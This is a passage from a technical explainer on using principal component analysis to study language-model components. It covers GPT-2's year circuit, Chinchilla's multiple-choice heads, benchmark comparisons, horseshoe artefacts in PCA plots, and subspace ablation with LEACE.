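| 40 | (2, 4, 10) | (−2, 0, 0) | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| 60 | (4, 6, 10) | (0, 2, 0) | 1.4 | −1.4 |
| 80 | (8, 6, 10) | (4, 2, 0) | 4.2 | 1.4 |

The average output is (4, 4, 10). The principal directions are $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which accounts for 83% of the variance, and $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which accounts for the other 17%. The first coordinate rises with the year and the second is high for the earliest and latest years, so the plot shows the years in order along a U-shaped curve.

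### How the choices change the plot

The directions PCA finds depend on the choice of inputs. Suppose we add four prompts with a different noun, and the new noun raises the third number from 10 to 20. The first direction now separates the nouns and explains 68% of the variance. The steady rise with the year moves to the second direction, which explains 27%, and the bend no longer appears in a two-dimensional plot, even though the component responds to the year exactly as before.

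**Position.** In a model like GPT-2, information flows only forward through the text, so no component's output can depend on the start year before it appears. A plot from an earlier position can show only other differences between the prompts. At the start year's own position, every component receives the year as part of its input. The end of the sentence is the informative position for this task, because the MLPs act there and some component has to bring the year to them.

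Without centring (step 3), the first direction in the four-year example points almost exactly along the average output and accounts for 93% of the total sum of squares. The four years lie on a straight line in the plot, and the bend moves to the third direction. Someone who saw only the plots with and without centring might conclude that one component stores years on a curve and another on a line.

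**Scaling.** If the first number in every vector were ten times as large, the leading direction would mostly reflect that number and account for more than 99% of the variance. The years 20 and 40 would almost coincide on the first axis, because they have the same first number. Real models have a few unusually large dimensions, and some tokens have very long vectors. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) divides each vector by its own length before centring the data. This limits the influence of the long vectors but does not remove a large dimension that all the vectors share, and it discards any information in the length of the component's output.

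### Years in order in GPT-2

Hanna and colleagues applied PCA to 97 prompts, one for each start year from 02 to 98, and plotted the first two coordinates of several vectors from the end of the sentence. For the input to MLP 8, the years increase clockwise around the plot. The inputs to the other MLPs in the circuit are also ordered by year, and so is the output of a7.h10, one of the heads that supply MLP 8. As a control, they plotted the output of a7.h8, a head in the same layer but outside the circuit, and found no such order.

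If the order came from the prompts alone, or from applying PCA to any 97 vectors at this position, the control head a7.h8 should show it too, but it does not. This supports the claim that the circuit's heads bring ordered information about the year to the end of the sentence, where the MLPs can use it.

Finding the years in order in the heads' outputs gives little reason to think that the heads produce the order. Hanna and colleagues also plotted the embeddings of the two-digit years and found them already in order, except for 02 to 09, which form a separate cluster. A head copies a linear function of the residual stream at the start year's position, so any order there tends to carry over to the head's output unless the head's matrices flatten the directions that hold the order. Hanna and colleagues conclude that the heads need only bring the two groups of years together and move the information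 to the final position.

The same argument limits what the control can show, because a head that doesn't attend to the start year has no year information to put in order. A stronger control would be a head outside the circuit that does attend to the start year. If its output were also ordered by year, the order would come from copying a year and wouldn't be evidence of anything specific to this circuit.

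The plot also doesn't show whether the MLPs use the order. Hanna and colleagues had reason to suspect that they do, because in earlier work by Liu and colleagues, a small transformer trained on modular addition developed orderly number representations only once it stopped overfitting and began to generalise. But ordered curves can also arise by default, and removing the plotted dimensions had little effect on GPT-2's performance.

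### Compressing attention heads in Chinchilla

PCA can also support a causal experiment in which the researcher keeps only the leading directions and checks whether the model still works. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) did this in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, using Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model. They studied multiple-choice questions with answers labeled A to D. The components with the largest direct effects included "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer and raise that letter's logit.

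To find out how these heads pick the right label, Lieberum and colleagues looked at the vectors the heads compare and not at their outputs. From 1,024 prompts, they collected each head's query $q$ at the final token and its keys $k$ at the four labels. They split both into an average and a remainder that depends on the prompt, $q = q_\mu + q_\delta$ and $k = k_\mu + k_\delta$. The attention score then has three parts:

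$$q \cdot k = q_\delta \cdot k_\delta + q_\mu \cdot k_\delta + q \cdot k_\mu.$$

The last part is the same for all four labels, so it can't distinguish between them. Of the other two parts, only $q_\delta \cdot k_\delta$ contained significant information about which label was correct. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that the average query distinguishes labels from other tokens. Centring therefore separates two functions of the head here. The researchers applied the SVD to the centred queries and keys together, but didn't centre the head's values, which are the vectors it copies.

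Three directions captured roughly 65% to 80% of the variance in the queries and keys, and 80% to 90% in the values. For the head with the largest direct effect, the keys form four clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, and each query points towards the cluster of the correct label. The centres of four groups, measured from their common average, span at most three dimensions, so any head that distinguishes four labels could have most of its variance in three directions. The queries are much less cleanly separated than the keys, perhaps because the model's predictions are sometimes uncertain.

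The share of variance doesn't show whether the discarded directions matter, so Lieberum and colleagues ran two tests. Using only the three-dimensional queries, keys and values, the heads' direct effect on the logits was about the same as with the full vectors. Then they tested the total effect:

1. Take two prompts with different right answers, and store the heads' queries and keys from the second.
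2. Run the first prompt, but compute the heads' attention at the final token from the stored vectors, reduced to three dimensions.
3. Measure how strongly the model now favours the second prompt's answer, and compare with a run that uses the full stored vectors.

The reduced vectors worked as well as the full ones, so three dimensions are enough to carry what these heads' attention contributes to the choice of label. Patching only these heads recovered less of the model's performance than patching all 45 heads and MLPs with large direct effects, so the result doesn't show that three dimensions account for all of that performance.

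The next task was to say what the three dimensions mean. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that they encode "the Nth item in a list", and repeated the patching experiment on altered prompts:

| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Periods or semicolons between the answers instead of line breaks | no significant difference |
| No introductory sentence | no significant difference |
| Random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B, P | recovered only a third to a half of the loss |
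| Numbers 1 to 4 as labels | the heads seemed not to contribute, and the model did badly even without patching |

The dimensions worked with random letters, but less well than with A to D, so Lieberum and colleagues conclude that they mix a general feature for list position with something specific to ABCD. With unfamiliar labels, the queries and keys still pointed in roughly the usual directions but lay closer to the average, which weakens the match between them. Absolute position in the text probably doesn't explain the result, because the patch worked even though the two prompts usually had different lengths.

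The compressed values failed on new labels for a simpler reason. The values encode which letter to copy, and directions computed from A, B, C and D don't cover other letters. A subspace found with PCA can therefore work for the prompts used to compute it but fail on slightly different ones.

Lieberum and colleagues also compare their PCA approach with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a subspace to behave like a chosen variable. PCA doesn't use the hypothesis to pick the subspace, so it is less likely to produce an artificial one that merely fits the hypothesis. However, it is more likely to miss an important subspace that accounts for little of the variance.

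### What other methods optimise

PCA picks out whatever varies most, which may not be what a researcher cares about. Several related methods replace variance with a different criterion.

**Differences between paired prompts.** One can also apply PCA to the differences $d_i = c(x_i) - c(x_i')$ between the component's outputs on each prompt $x_i$ and its counterfactual $x_i'$. Any contribution that is the same in both prompts cancels. In the example with two nouns, pairing each prompt with a 01 prompt that has the same noun would remove the noun from the plot and leave the year. If all the prompts share the noun and the century, however, the counterfactual output is the same vector for every prompt, so the plot after centring is identical to the ordinary one. Without centring, the leading direction also reflects the average difference between the two kinds of prompt.

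**Singular vectors of attention weights.** An SVD can also start from the model's weights, with no prompts at all. The attention score between a later position $d$ and an earlier position $s$, before the softmax, is

$$x_d^{\top}\, \Omega\, x_s = \sum_k (x_d \cdot u_k)\, \sigma_k\, (v_k \cdot x_s), \qquad \Omega = W_Q W_K^{\top}.$$

Each pair $(u_k, v_k)$ acts as a channel, since the score rises when one position has a component along $u_k$ and the other along $v_k$. A large $\sigma_k$ means that the head is sensitive to that pair, whether or not the pair is active on much text. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) split a head's input on a particular prompt into what each earlier component wrote along each channel, then remove the most influential pieces until the head no longer attends to the token being studied.

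They include the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. The average circuit has 45 nodes, compared with 176 for an earlier version of the method, and most of the signals across their three tasks use a single channel. This is compatible with a two-dimensional curve of years, because one direction may be enough to make a head attend to the start year, while the plot for a7.h10 shows what the head copies from that position.

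**Independent component analysis (ICA).** PCA can give a low rank to a direction that matters on a few tokens but hardly varies on the rest. If a direction has the value 10 on one token in a hundred and 0 otherwise, its variance is about 1, and PCA will rank it below a direction of normally distributed noise with a variance of 4. ICA first whitens the data, which means rescaling it so that every direction has a variance of 1. It then looks for directions whose values are as far as possible from a normal, bell-shaped distribution, which makes the rare, strong direction stand out.

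Liu and Han fitted ICA to one million activations from each layer of three small models. In GPT-2 small, one direction in layer 6 responds to financial contexts, and in one sentence it stays active across "bank", "deposit", "check" and "cash". They also tested how well a simple classifier could recognise a topic or other concept from a few ICA or PCA components. ICA did consistently better in all three models, which suggests that directions with unusually distributed activations tend to capture such concepts better than directions with high variance.

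However, they worked with the residual stream and mention component outputs only as a next step. ICA also needs far more data than the greater-than plot uses. If the 97 inputs to MLP 8 vary in all 96 directions that 97 centred points can span, ICA's whitening step makes every pair of years equally far apart, which erases their order.

**Local regions.** PCA fits one set of directions to all the data. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, instead use a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), which divides the space into regions and gives each its own centre and its own few directions. A vector in region $k$ has the form

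$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the centre, the columns of $W_k$ are the local directions, $z$ holds the coordinates and $\epsilon$ is noise. Training adjusts the regions to make the observed vectors as probable as possible. Shafran and colleagues used 100 million residual-stream vectors per model layer, up to 32,000 regions, and ten directions per region. In Llama 3.1 8B, one region covers film and book genres, and its local directions separate fantasy, television and detective stories. Such a model might suit the year embeddings, where a single PCA has to describe both the cluster of 02 to 09 and the curve of later years.

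### Benchmark results

Benchmarks from 2025 include PCA among their baselines. One of them, *AxBench* (2025), tests how well a direction detects a concept in text or steers the model towards it. Its main finding was that simple baselines outperform SAEs, but *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes this. PCA is one of several baselines in *AxBench*, so the finding does not show that PCA in particular works well.

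The causal variable track of *MIB* is closer to the question of what a component carries. It tests whether a method can locate a variable, such as the continent of a city, so that swapping in its value from another prompt changes the answer accordingly. For PCA and SAEs, a training step learns which of the directions to swap. The baseline applies the same step to the plain coordinates of the vector. DAS learns the directions themselves. The table gives accuracies in percent. Shafran and colleagues measured those for MFA and took the rest from the benchmark. In the last task, the variable is the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question.

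| Model | Variable | PCA | SAE | Plain coordinates | MFA | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 69.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 58.0 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| | Answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 82.1 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 78.1 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 63.1 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
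| | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 60.4 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| | Answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 75.0 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

PCA beats the plain coordinates in only one of the eight rows, by 0.3 points, and trails DAS by 7 to 17 points. DAS has an advantage over PCA because it trains on the variable it has to find, but the plain coordinates go through the same selection step as the PCA directions. Rotating the vectors towards their directions of greatest variance therefore did not make these variables easier to isolate, and often made them harder to isolate. *MIB* reports that PCA did "very poorly" on the multiple-choice task, which is hard to reconcile with the scores of 77.9 and 74.3. The difference may come from how each comparison combines results across layers.

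The MFA scores suggest one reason why a single set of directions falls short. When Shafran and colleagues used only the centres of the regions in Gemma, the scores for continent, language and country hardly changed, but the score for answer position fell from 80% to 39%. The facts about a city depend mostly on which region a vector is in, while the position of an answer depends on smaller differences within a region. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on the same benchmark, also reports substantial gains from methods that transform the vectors nonlinearly before swapping. For some variables, then, a flat subspace may not work well even if its directions are chosen by a better criterion than variance.

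## Patterns that PCA produces without a matching mechanism

PCA plots items in order along a curve whenever items that are close together in some ordering are also similar, whatever the network does with them. A plot with the years in order along a curve therefore doesn't show that the network has a mechanism that uses that order. High variance along a direction doesn't show that later layers use that direction either.

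### Why an ordering gives an arc

The coordinates in a PCA plot depend only on how similar the items are to one another, as measured by the dot products of their centred outputs. The matrix $XX^{\top}$ holds the dot product of every pair, and the SVD gives $XX^{\top} = U\Sigma^2U^{\top}$. The coordinates on each axis are therefore an eigenvector of $XX^{\top}$ (a vector that the matrix stretches without turning), scaled by the corresponding singular value.

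Take five items in a row, and suppose that their covariance is 4 minus the distance between them. Centring subtracts each row's and each column's average and adds back the overall average:

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 4&3&2&1&0\\ 3&4&3&2&1\\ 2&3&4&3&2\\ 1&2&3&4&3\\ 0&1&2&3&4 \end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 2.4&0.8&-0.4&-1.2&-1.6\\ 0.8&1.2&0&-0.8&-1.2\\ -0.4&0&0.8&0&-0.4\\ -1.2&-0.8&0&1.2&0.8\\ -1.6&-1.2&-0.4&0.8&2.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

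The first two eigenvectors of the centred matrix give these coordinates:

| Item | First coordinate (65% of variance) | Second coordinate (18%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.38 | 0.62 |
| 2 | −0.85 | −0.24 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.76 |
| 4 | 0.85 | −0.24 |
| 5 | 1.38 | 0.62 |

The items lie in order along an arc, although the only thing we put in was a covariance that falls with distance.

To see where the arc comes from, multiply $K$ by any list of numbers $v$ that sums to zero, and look at how the result bends from one item to the next. Each column of $K$ is straight except for a kink at the item itself, so

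$$(Kv)_{i+1} - 2(Kv)_i + (Kv)_{i-1} = -2v_i.$$

If $v$ is an eigenvector of the centred matrix with eigenvalue $\lambda$, then $Kv$ equals $\lambda v$ plus a constant, and the constant drops out of the left side:

$$\lambda\,(v_{i+1} - 2v_i + v_{i-1}) = -2v_i.$$

A cosine has this property. For a cosine that advances by an angle $\omega$ per item, $v_{i+1} + v_{i-1} = 2\cos(\omega)\,v_i$, which gives

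$$\lambda = \frac{1}{1 - \cos\omega}.$$

The same calculation at the two ends allows only $\omega = \pi k/5$ for $k = 1, 2, 3, 4$. The corresponding eigenvalues are 5.24, 1.45, 0.76 and 0.55, so the slowest cosine is the first principal component. It completes half a cycle over the five items, and the second completes a full cycle. Up to sign and scale, the two coordinates are $\cos\theta$ and $\cos 2\theta$. Since $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, the points lie on a parabola. *The inherent capacity of neurons to learn order relations* (2026) uses this identity to explain curved plots of brain activity for items that people have learned in order.

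If the covariance falls with distance in time according to a different rule, the cosines are usually only approximate, but the arc remains. Nearby years must still be more similar than distant ones. If years were similar mainly when both were even or both odd, the first axis would separate even from odd years.

Now join the ends, so that item 5 is next to item 1. Each row of the matrix then contains 4, 3, 2, 2 and 3, starting from the item itself and going round. For any covariance $c(d)$ that depends only on the distance $d$ around a ring of $n$ items,

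$$\sum_j c(i-j)\cos\frac{2\pi k j}{n} = \cos\frac{2\pi k i}{n}\,\sum_d c(d)\cos\frac{2\pi k d}{n},$$

because the sine terms on the two sides of item $i$ cancel. The sum on the right doesn't depend on $i$, so the cosine is an eigenvector. The same holds for the sine of the same frequency, with the same eigenvalue. Plotting one against the other gives a circle. In the five-item ring, the points form a regular pentagon with 87% of the variance. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, relates principal components to waves in the same way for physical systems on a regular grid.

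### Horseshoes, random walks and phantom oscillations

Statisticians knew these curves long before anyone applied PCA to language models. Archaeologists found them when putting finds in chronological order, and ecologists when comparing sites along a slope. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, worked out the mathematics for votes in the United States House of Representatives. They measured how often each pair of 401 members disagreed across 669 roll calls from 2005, then used multidimensional scaling, a relative of PCA, to place similar members close together. The members formed two horseshoes, one for each party. PCA on the votes themselves produced a similar picture.

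Diaconis and colleagues' model of a single party has one variable, a member's position between left and right. If members are evenly spaced and similarity falls exponentially with distance, the first two axes are close to a sine and a cosine, and the plot is a horseshoe. The second axis comes from the same ordering as the first, so a researcher who read it as a second political dimension would be mistaken. Diaconis and colleagues also cite a follow-up by de Leeuw, which uses a general property of similarity matrices of this kind to show that the first axis always rises along the ordering and the second has a single peak or trough. This may be why horseshoes are so common.

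The order along the curve was still informative. It mostly agreed with an advocacy group's ratings of how liberal the members were, but it didn't match ideology exactly. Two Republicans with identical ratings of 15% ranked 248th and 373rd in the plot because each had taken the liberal side on three of the group's 20 chosen votes, with no votes in common among those three.

An arc doesn't even require a meaningful variable. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a point that moves by a random step at each moment. In a space with many dimensions, random steps are almost at right angles to one another, so the squared distance between two positions grows in proportion to the number of steps between them. The five items above have the same property. For a long walk, component $k$ has a share of the variance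 of

$$\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2},$$

which is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found that plotting any two leading components against each other gave a smooth Lissajous curve, the figure traced by two oscillations at right angles. Their warning concerned plots of how a network's weights move during training, where researchers had noticed that two components capture most of the variance. In the networks they trained, the variances resembled those of a random walk with drift.

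A large share of variance in a few components is therefore weak evidence that the data have only a few underlying causes. Onatski and Wang make this point for economic data that drift over time in *Spurious Factor Analysis* (2021). Even when such data have no common factors, a few components account for nearly all the variation, and the standard criteria for counting factors wrongly indicate that common factors exist.

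In neuroscience, the pattern can look like a rhythm. Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) showed that PCA produces oscillating components from signals that are smooth, or that have the same shape but start at different times, even when the signals themselves do not oscillate. Dyer and Kording discuss Shinn's paper in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023).

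For shifted signals, a short calculation in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (2016) shows how this happens. Suppose every neuron responds with the same bell-shaped signal $z(t)$, but neuron $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a small delay or advance $\tau_i$. Then

$$y_i(t) = a_i z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i z(t) + a_i\tau_i z'(t) + \dots$$

Without the shifts, all responses are multiples of one curve, and PCA finds a single component. The shifts add the slope $z'(t)$, which is positive on one side of the bell and negative on the other. The next term adds a curve with three humps. Plotted in order, these components look like waves of increasing frequency, even though the neurons share one signal that rises and falls once.

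Dyer and Kording conclude that a PCA result is compatible with many different realities. They illustrate this with three datasets that have identical principal components: a round cloud of points, several separate clouds, and a line drawing of a dinosaur.

*Systematic analysis on the horse-shoe-like effect in PCA plots of scRNA-seq data* (2024) treats the horseshoe as a meaningful sign of gradual progression, not an artefact. In data on gene activity in single cells, the horseshoe appears when the data can be sorted into a continuous band, with each cell sharing active genes with its neighbours, and disappears when the data form separate blocks. This is consistent with the derivation above, where the arc depends on similarity falling gradually. The horseshoe is therefore evidence about the similarities in the data, but not about what produced them.

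### Word statistics and the years in GPT-2

For language models, there is now a fairly detailed account of where the smooth similarity comes from. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from simple word embeddings, which depend only on how often pairs of words appear near each other. With enough dimensions, the dot product of two words' vectors is approximately

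$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities. The value is positive if the words appear together more often than chance would predict.

In Wikipedia, this quantity depends mostly on the time between two dates. April appears with May about as often as October appears with November, after adjusting for how common each word is, and a similar rule holds for pairs of years. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, and it is the condition in the derivation above, so months should form a circle and years should form an open arc.

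Both shapes appear in embeddings computed from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and in the internal vectors of Gemma 2 2B. The leading components of the Wikipedia embeddings for the years 1700 to 2020 trace the predicted Lissajous curves. The theory gets the components' frequencies and relative sizes about right, but usually not their absolute sizes. The curves also have small kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss the wars that the statistics of those years differ from those of neighbouring years.

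The geometry also depends on words outside the ordering. When Karkada and colleagues set the statistics for every pair of months to chance level, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Words like "ski" and "beach" keep the months in order because they also go with certain times of year. The twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

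In the same theory, the slow components contain enough information for a linear probe to recover the approximate year. Successfully decoding a year from a model's activations may therefore be as much a default result as the arc.

Karkada and colleagues didn't test GPT-2, so it is an inference that smooth similarity alone would produce the arc of years in GPT-2. The inference is plausible because GPT-2's embeddings already have most of this order and heads tend to preserve it when they copy, but it could be wrong. GPT-2's token "32" appears in prices, ages and scores as well as in years, so its statistics differ from those of a four-digit year in Wikipedia. A uniform fall in similarity also wouldn't produce the separate cluster of 02 to 09. And if the similarity of a7.h10's outputs doesn't depend mainly on the distance between start years, the arc needs another explanation.

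### Variance and use

Even if a pattern reflects something particular to the network, later layers may not use the directions along which a component's output varies most. For example, a component might write only two numbers, the first depending on the start year and the second on whether the sentence requires a later or an earlier year. A later layer might ignore the first number and multiply the second by 4 to get the logit of later years minus the logit of earlier ones.

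| Start year | Sentence asks for | First number | Second number | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | a later year | −10 | 1 | 4 |
| 20 | an earlier year | −10 | −1 | −4 |
| 80 | a later year | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| 80 | an earlier year | 10 | −1 | −4 |

The first direction accounts for 99% of the variance, and a plot of it would separate the two start years perfectly. But replacing the first number with its average of 0 leaves every output unchanged. Replacing the second number with its average makes every logit difference 0, so the model's outputs no longer distinguish the two kinds of sentence.

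In general, if a later part of the network reads the output through a vector $w$, the variance of what it reads is

$$\operatorname{Var}(w \cdot c) = \sum_k \operatorname{Var}_k\,(w \cdot v_k)^2,$$

where $\operatorname{Var}_k$ is the variance along principal direction $v_k$. In the example this is 100 × 0² + 1 × 4² = 16. PCA supplies $\operatorname{Var}_k$ and leaves out the other factor. Real MLPs aren't linear, so the factor changes from prompt to prompt, but a small direction can still matter a lot if later layers are very sensitive to it.

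The directions that PCA finds sometimes account for a component's effect, but not always. In Chinchilla, three leading directions were enough to reproduce what the attention of the "correct letter" heads contributes. In GPT-2, Hanna and colleagues saw little change when they removed the directions they had plotted.

Two directions may not capture everything the greater-than task needs, because the cutoff has to fall between neighbouring years such as 32 and 33, where the slow cosines hardly change. If covariance fell linearly with distance, as in the five-item example, every component would contribute equally to the squared differences between neighbours. With 97 start years and therefore 96 components, the first two would hold 76% of the variance but only 2/96, or about 2%, of those squared differences. GPT-2's similarities need not follow this rule exactly, but a plot that looks nearly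 complete could still omit most of what places a sharp cutoff.

### Controls for a PCA plot

Several controls can help to tell a default pattern from an informative one, but a default arc passes most of them.

| Control | What it can reveal | Does a default arc pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the year labels and measure the order again | the order is no better than chance | yes, easily |
| Repeat the plot in a network with random weights | the order comes from the prompts or the architecture, not from training | usually, because random embeddings have no order |
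| Plot components outside the circuit | the order isn't specific to the circuit | yes if those components ignore the year, no if they copy it |
| Find the directions on some prompts and plot others | the directions fit accidents of the chosen prompts | yes |
| Generate null data with matched smoothness | the plot contains nothing beyond smooth similarity | no |

Shuffling the labels is a weak control because it destroys all order at once, so a difference from the shuffled data shows only that the plot has some order. A network with random weights is a weak control for a similar reason. If its plot shows no arc, then training produced the arc in the trained network's plot, but training on word statistics could do that without any greater-than task. A more specific control would keep GPT-2's trained embeddings and replace only the matrices $W_V W_O$ of one head with random ones. A random projection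 roughly preserves distances, so if the years stay in order, the order in the real head's output doesn't require a specially trained head.

Testing on held-out data protects against a different error, which is that PCA also fits the noise in its sample. *Sleep reveals dynamics integrating and segregating movement and stimulus representations in V1* (2026) finds the components on four fifths of its neural recordings, projects the remaining fifth onto them, and measures how much of its variance they capture. It then shuffles the identities of the cells in the test data 10,000 times to estimate how much variance the same components would capture by chance. For the years, one could find the directions using prompts with some nouns and then plot prompts with other nouns.

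The most useful comparison is with null data that keep the ordinary structure and lack only the feature in question. In *Stratified Palliobulbar and Midbrain Circuits Control the Timing and Acoustics* (2026), a study of learned vocalisations, the researchers compared the first component of neural activity with the loudness of the sound. Their null data kept the overall firing rate and the bursts but scrambled their order in time, and they recomputed the component for each of 1,000 shuffles. An equivalent test for the years could go as follows:

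1. For each distance from 0 to 96, average the dot products of a7.h10's outputs over all pairs of start years that far apart.
2. Build a 97-by-97 covariance matrix from these averages. If it has negative eigenvalues, which no real covariance can have, set them to zero.
3. Draw many random sets of 97 vectors with this covariance, and apply PCA to each. The vectors should have no more than 64 dimensions, because a head in GPT-2 small can't write in more.
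4. Compare the real plot with the random ones on a feature chosen in advance, such as the gap between 09 and 10 or a jump at the start of each decade.

The random sets will contain arcs too, so the arc won't stand out. A gap or a kink might stand out, as the kinks at the world wars do in the Wikipedia embeddings, and would then need its own explanation.

A default pattern can still be part of the mechanism. Karkada and colleagues trace the geometry to word statistics but also hold that models use it. They cite other researchers' work in which language models use curved representations to decide where to break a line and circular ones to add months or weekdays. GPT-2's MLPs learned to predict years from the embeddings and whatever the heads copied from them. If those vectors were already in order, training could easily have produced MLPs that depend on the order. The arc would then help explain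 the model's answers, even if it exists because of smooth similarity.

The controls therefore limit what we can conclude from the plot, but they can't establish what the model computes, because the matched null data would give the same result whether or not the model's MLPs read the arc. Testing whether they do requires changing the vectors and measuring the effect on the output.

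## Removing a subspace to test whether the model needs it

The most direct way to test a PCA plot is to remove the directions it shows and check whether the model can still do the task. Hanna and colleagues tried this on the greater-than task, and GPT-2's performance barely dropped. Several explanations fit that result, and we can't choose between them without knowing exactly what they removed.

### Projection ablation

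Let the columns of $V$ be the chosen directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, and let $\bar{c}$ be a component's average output. Projection ablation replaces the output $c$ with

$$c' = c - VV^{\top}(c - \bar{c}).$$

The product $V^{\top}(c - \bar{c})$ gives the coordinates that a PCA plot shows. Multiplying by $V$ turns them back into a vector, and subtracting that vector from $c$ sets every prompt's coordinates in the subspace to their average. The part of $c$ perpendicular to the subspace stays the same.

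In the earlier example with four start years and outputs of three numbers, removing the first principal direction, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, has this effect:

| Start year | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | (2, 0, 10) | (5, 3, 10) |
| 40 | (2, 4, 10) | (3, 5, 10) |
| 60 | (4, 6, 10) | (3, 5, 10) |
| 80 | (8, 6, 10) | (5, 3, 10) |

Removing the first direction eliminates 83% of the variance, and later layers can no longer distinguish 20 from 80 or 40 from 60. They can still distinguish 20 from 40, whose outputs differ along the second direction. Removing both directions would turn all four outputs into (4, 4, 10).

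The formula subtracts the average first because otherwise, setting the first coordinate to zero would also delete the constant (4, 4, 0), which later layers may depend on. Mean ablation of a neuron often disrupts the model less than zero ablation for the same reason.

### Erasing everything a linear readout could use

PCA picks its directions without using the start years, so information about the year can remain in the directions that projection ablation leaves unchanged. Linear erasure instead uses the label to determine what to remove. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that edits vectors so that no linear classifier can predict the label better than one that always gives the same answer.

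The guarantee depends on the average vector of each class. A linear classifier computes scores $Ax + b$ from a vector $x$. With any convex loss, such as the cross-entropy used to train most classifiers, its average loss on a class is at least as high as its loss on that class's average vector. So if all classes have the same average vector, no linear classifier can do better than giving the same scores for every input. Belrose and colleagues also prove that if the averages differ, some linear classifier beats a constant answer. Erasing a label linearly therefore means making the class averages equal, or equivalently, making the covariance between the vectors and the label zero.

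Many edits would do this, including replacing every vector with zero. LEACE is the linear edit (plus a constant) that changes the vectors least on average, measured by squared distance:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+}PW\,(x - \mathbb{E}[x]).$$

Here $W$ whitens the data, as in ICA, and $W^{+}$ reverses this. The matrix $P$ projects onto the directions in which the whitened vectors covary with the label. The method has four steps:

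1. Subtract the average vector and whiten the result.
2. Keep only the part that lies in the directions related to the label.
3. Undo the whitening.
4. Subtract this part from the original vector.

Whitening matters when the label shares a direction with something else. Suppose a head writes two numbers, $n$ and $n + z$, where $n$ is 1 or −1 depending on the noun, and $z$ is 1 for a late start year and −1 for an early one, independent of the noun. Only the second number covaries with the year. Projection ablation would replace it with its average of 0, giving $(n, 0)$, which also removes the noun's contribution to that number. LEACE uses the first number to identify that contribution and keeps it, giving $(n, n)$. The average squared change is 1 with LEACE and 2 with projection ablation.

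### How the label decides what LEACE removes

The number of directions that LEACE removes depends on how the researcher encodes the label. A label with $k$ categories has $k$ class averages, which differ from their common average in at most $k - 1$ directions. Belrose and colleagues removed 17 dimensions from BERT's vectors to erase 18 parts of speech. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE removes at most one direction for a label with two categories. The same holds for any label that is a single number, because its covariance with the vector is a single vector.

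For start years from 02 to 98, the options differ greatly:

| Label | Directions removed, at most | What can survive |
|---|---|---|
| The year as one number | 1 | the bend in the curve of years, and spikes at individual years |
| The tens digit and the units digit, as two sets of categories | 18 | patterns specific to one combination of digits |
| One category per year | 96 | differences between prompts with the same start year |

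In the four-year example, erasing the year as a single number removes exactly the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ and gives the outputs in the projection ablation table above. A linear regression can no longer predict the year, but the outputs for years 20 and 40 still differ. Erasing the year as a categorical variable, with one category per year, makes every output (4, 4, 10).

When each year is its own category, LEACE removes every direction in which the averages for the years differ, including directions with very little variance, so it removes more than deleting the top principal components does. If the year is instead encoded as a single number, LEACE can remove less than a two-dimensional PCA ablation.

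### The greater-than result

Hanna and colleagues ablated the dimensions they had found with PCA and reported "little change in model performance", without giving a figure. They concluded that GPT-2 does not rely on those dimensions alone. They also used LEACE to erase linearly available information about the year from the outputs of attention heads. This reduced the probability difference from 81.7% to 64.7%, about 79% of its original value.

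The paper doesn't say how the year was encoded for LEACE, so a reader would have to check the published code. The encoding could almost reverse the meaning of the result. If the label was one number, each head lost at most one direction, and a drop of 17 percentage points would be a large effect for such a small edit. If each year had its own category, the edit was drastic, because the average outputs for the 97 start years could span all 64 dimensions in which a head can write. Erasure would then replace the head's whole output with its average, and the same drop would be surprisingly small.

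The score also needs a reference point, since a model with no information about the start year might not score zero. Suppose that GPT-2 normally spreads its probability evenly over the 20 years after the start year (fewer near the end of the century), and that after erasure it always gives the average of these predictions. Its probability difference would then be about 19%. A score of 64.7% suggests that the model still has much of the information it needs about the start year. However, a model that shifted its predictions towards very late years could reach this score without any such information. Cutoff sharpness would help distinguish the two explanations, since a model that gives the same prediction for every start year can't average more than about 1.0% on that measure.

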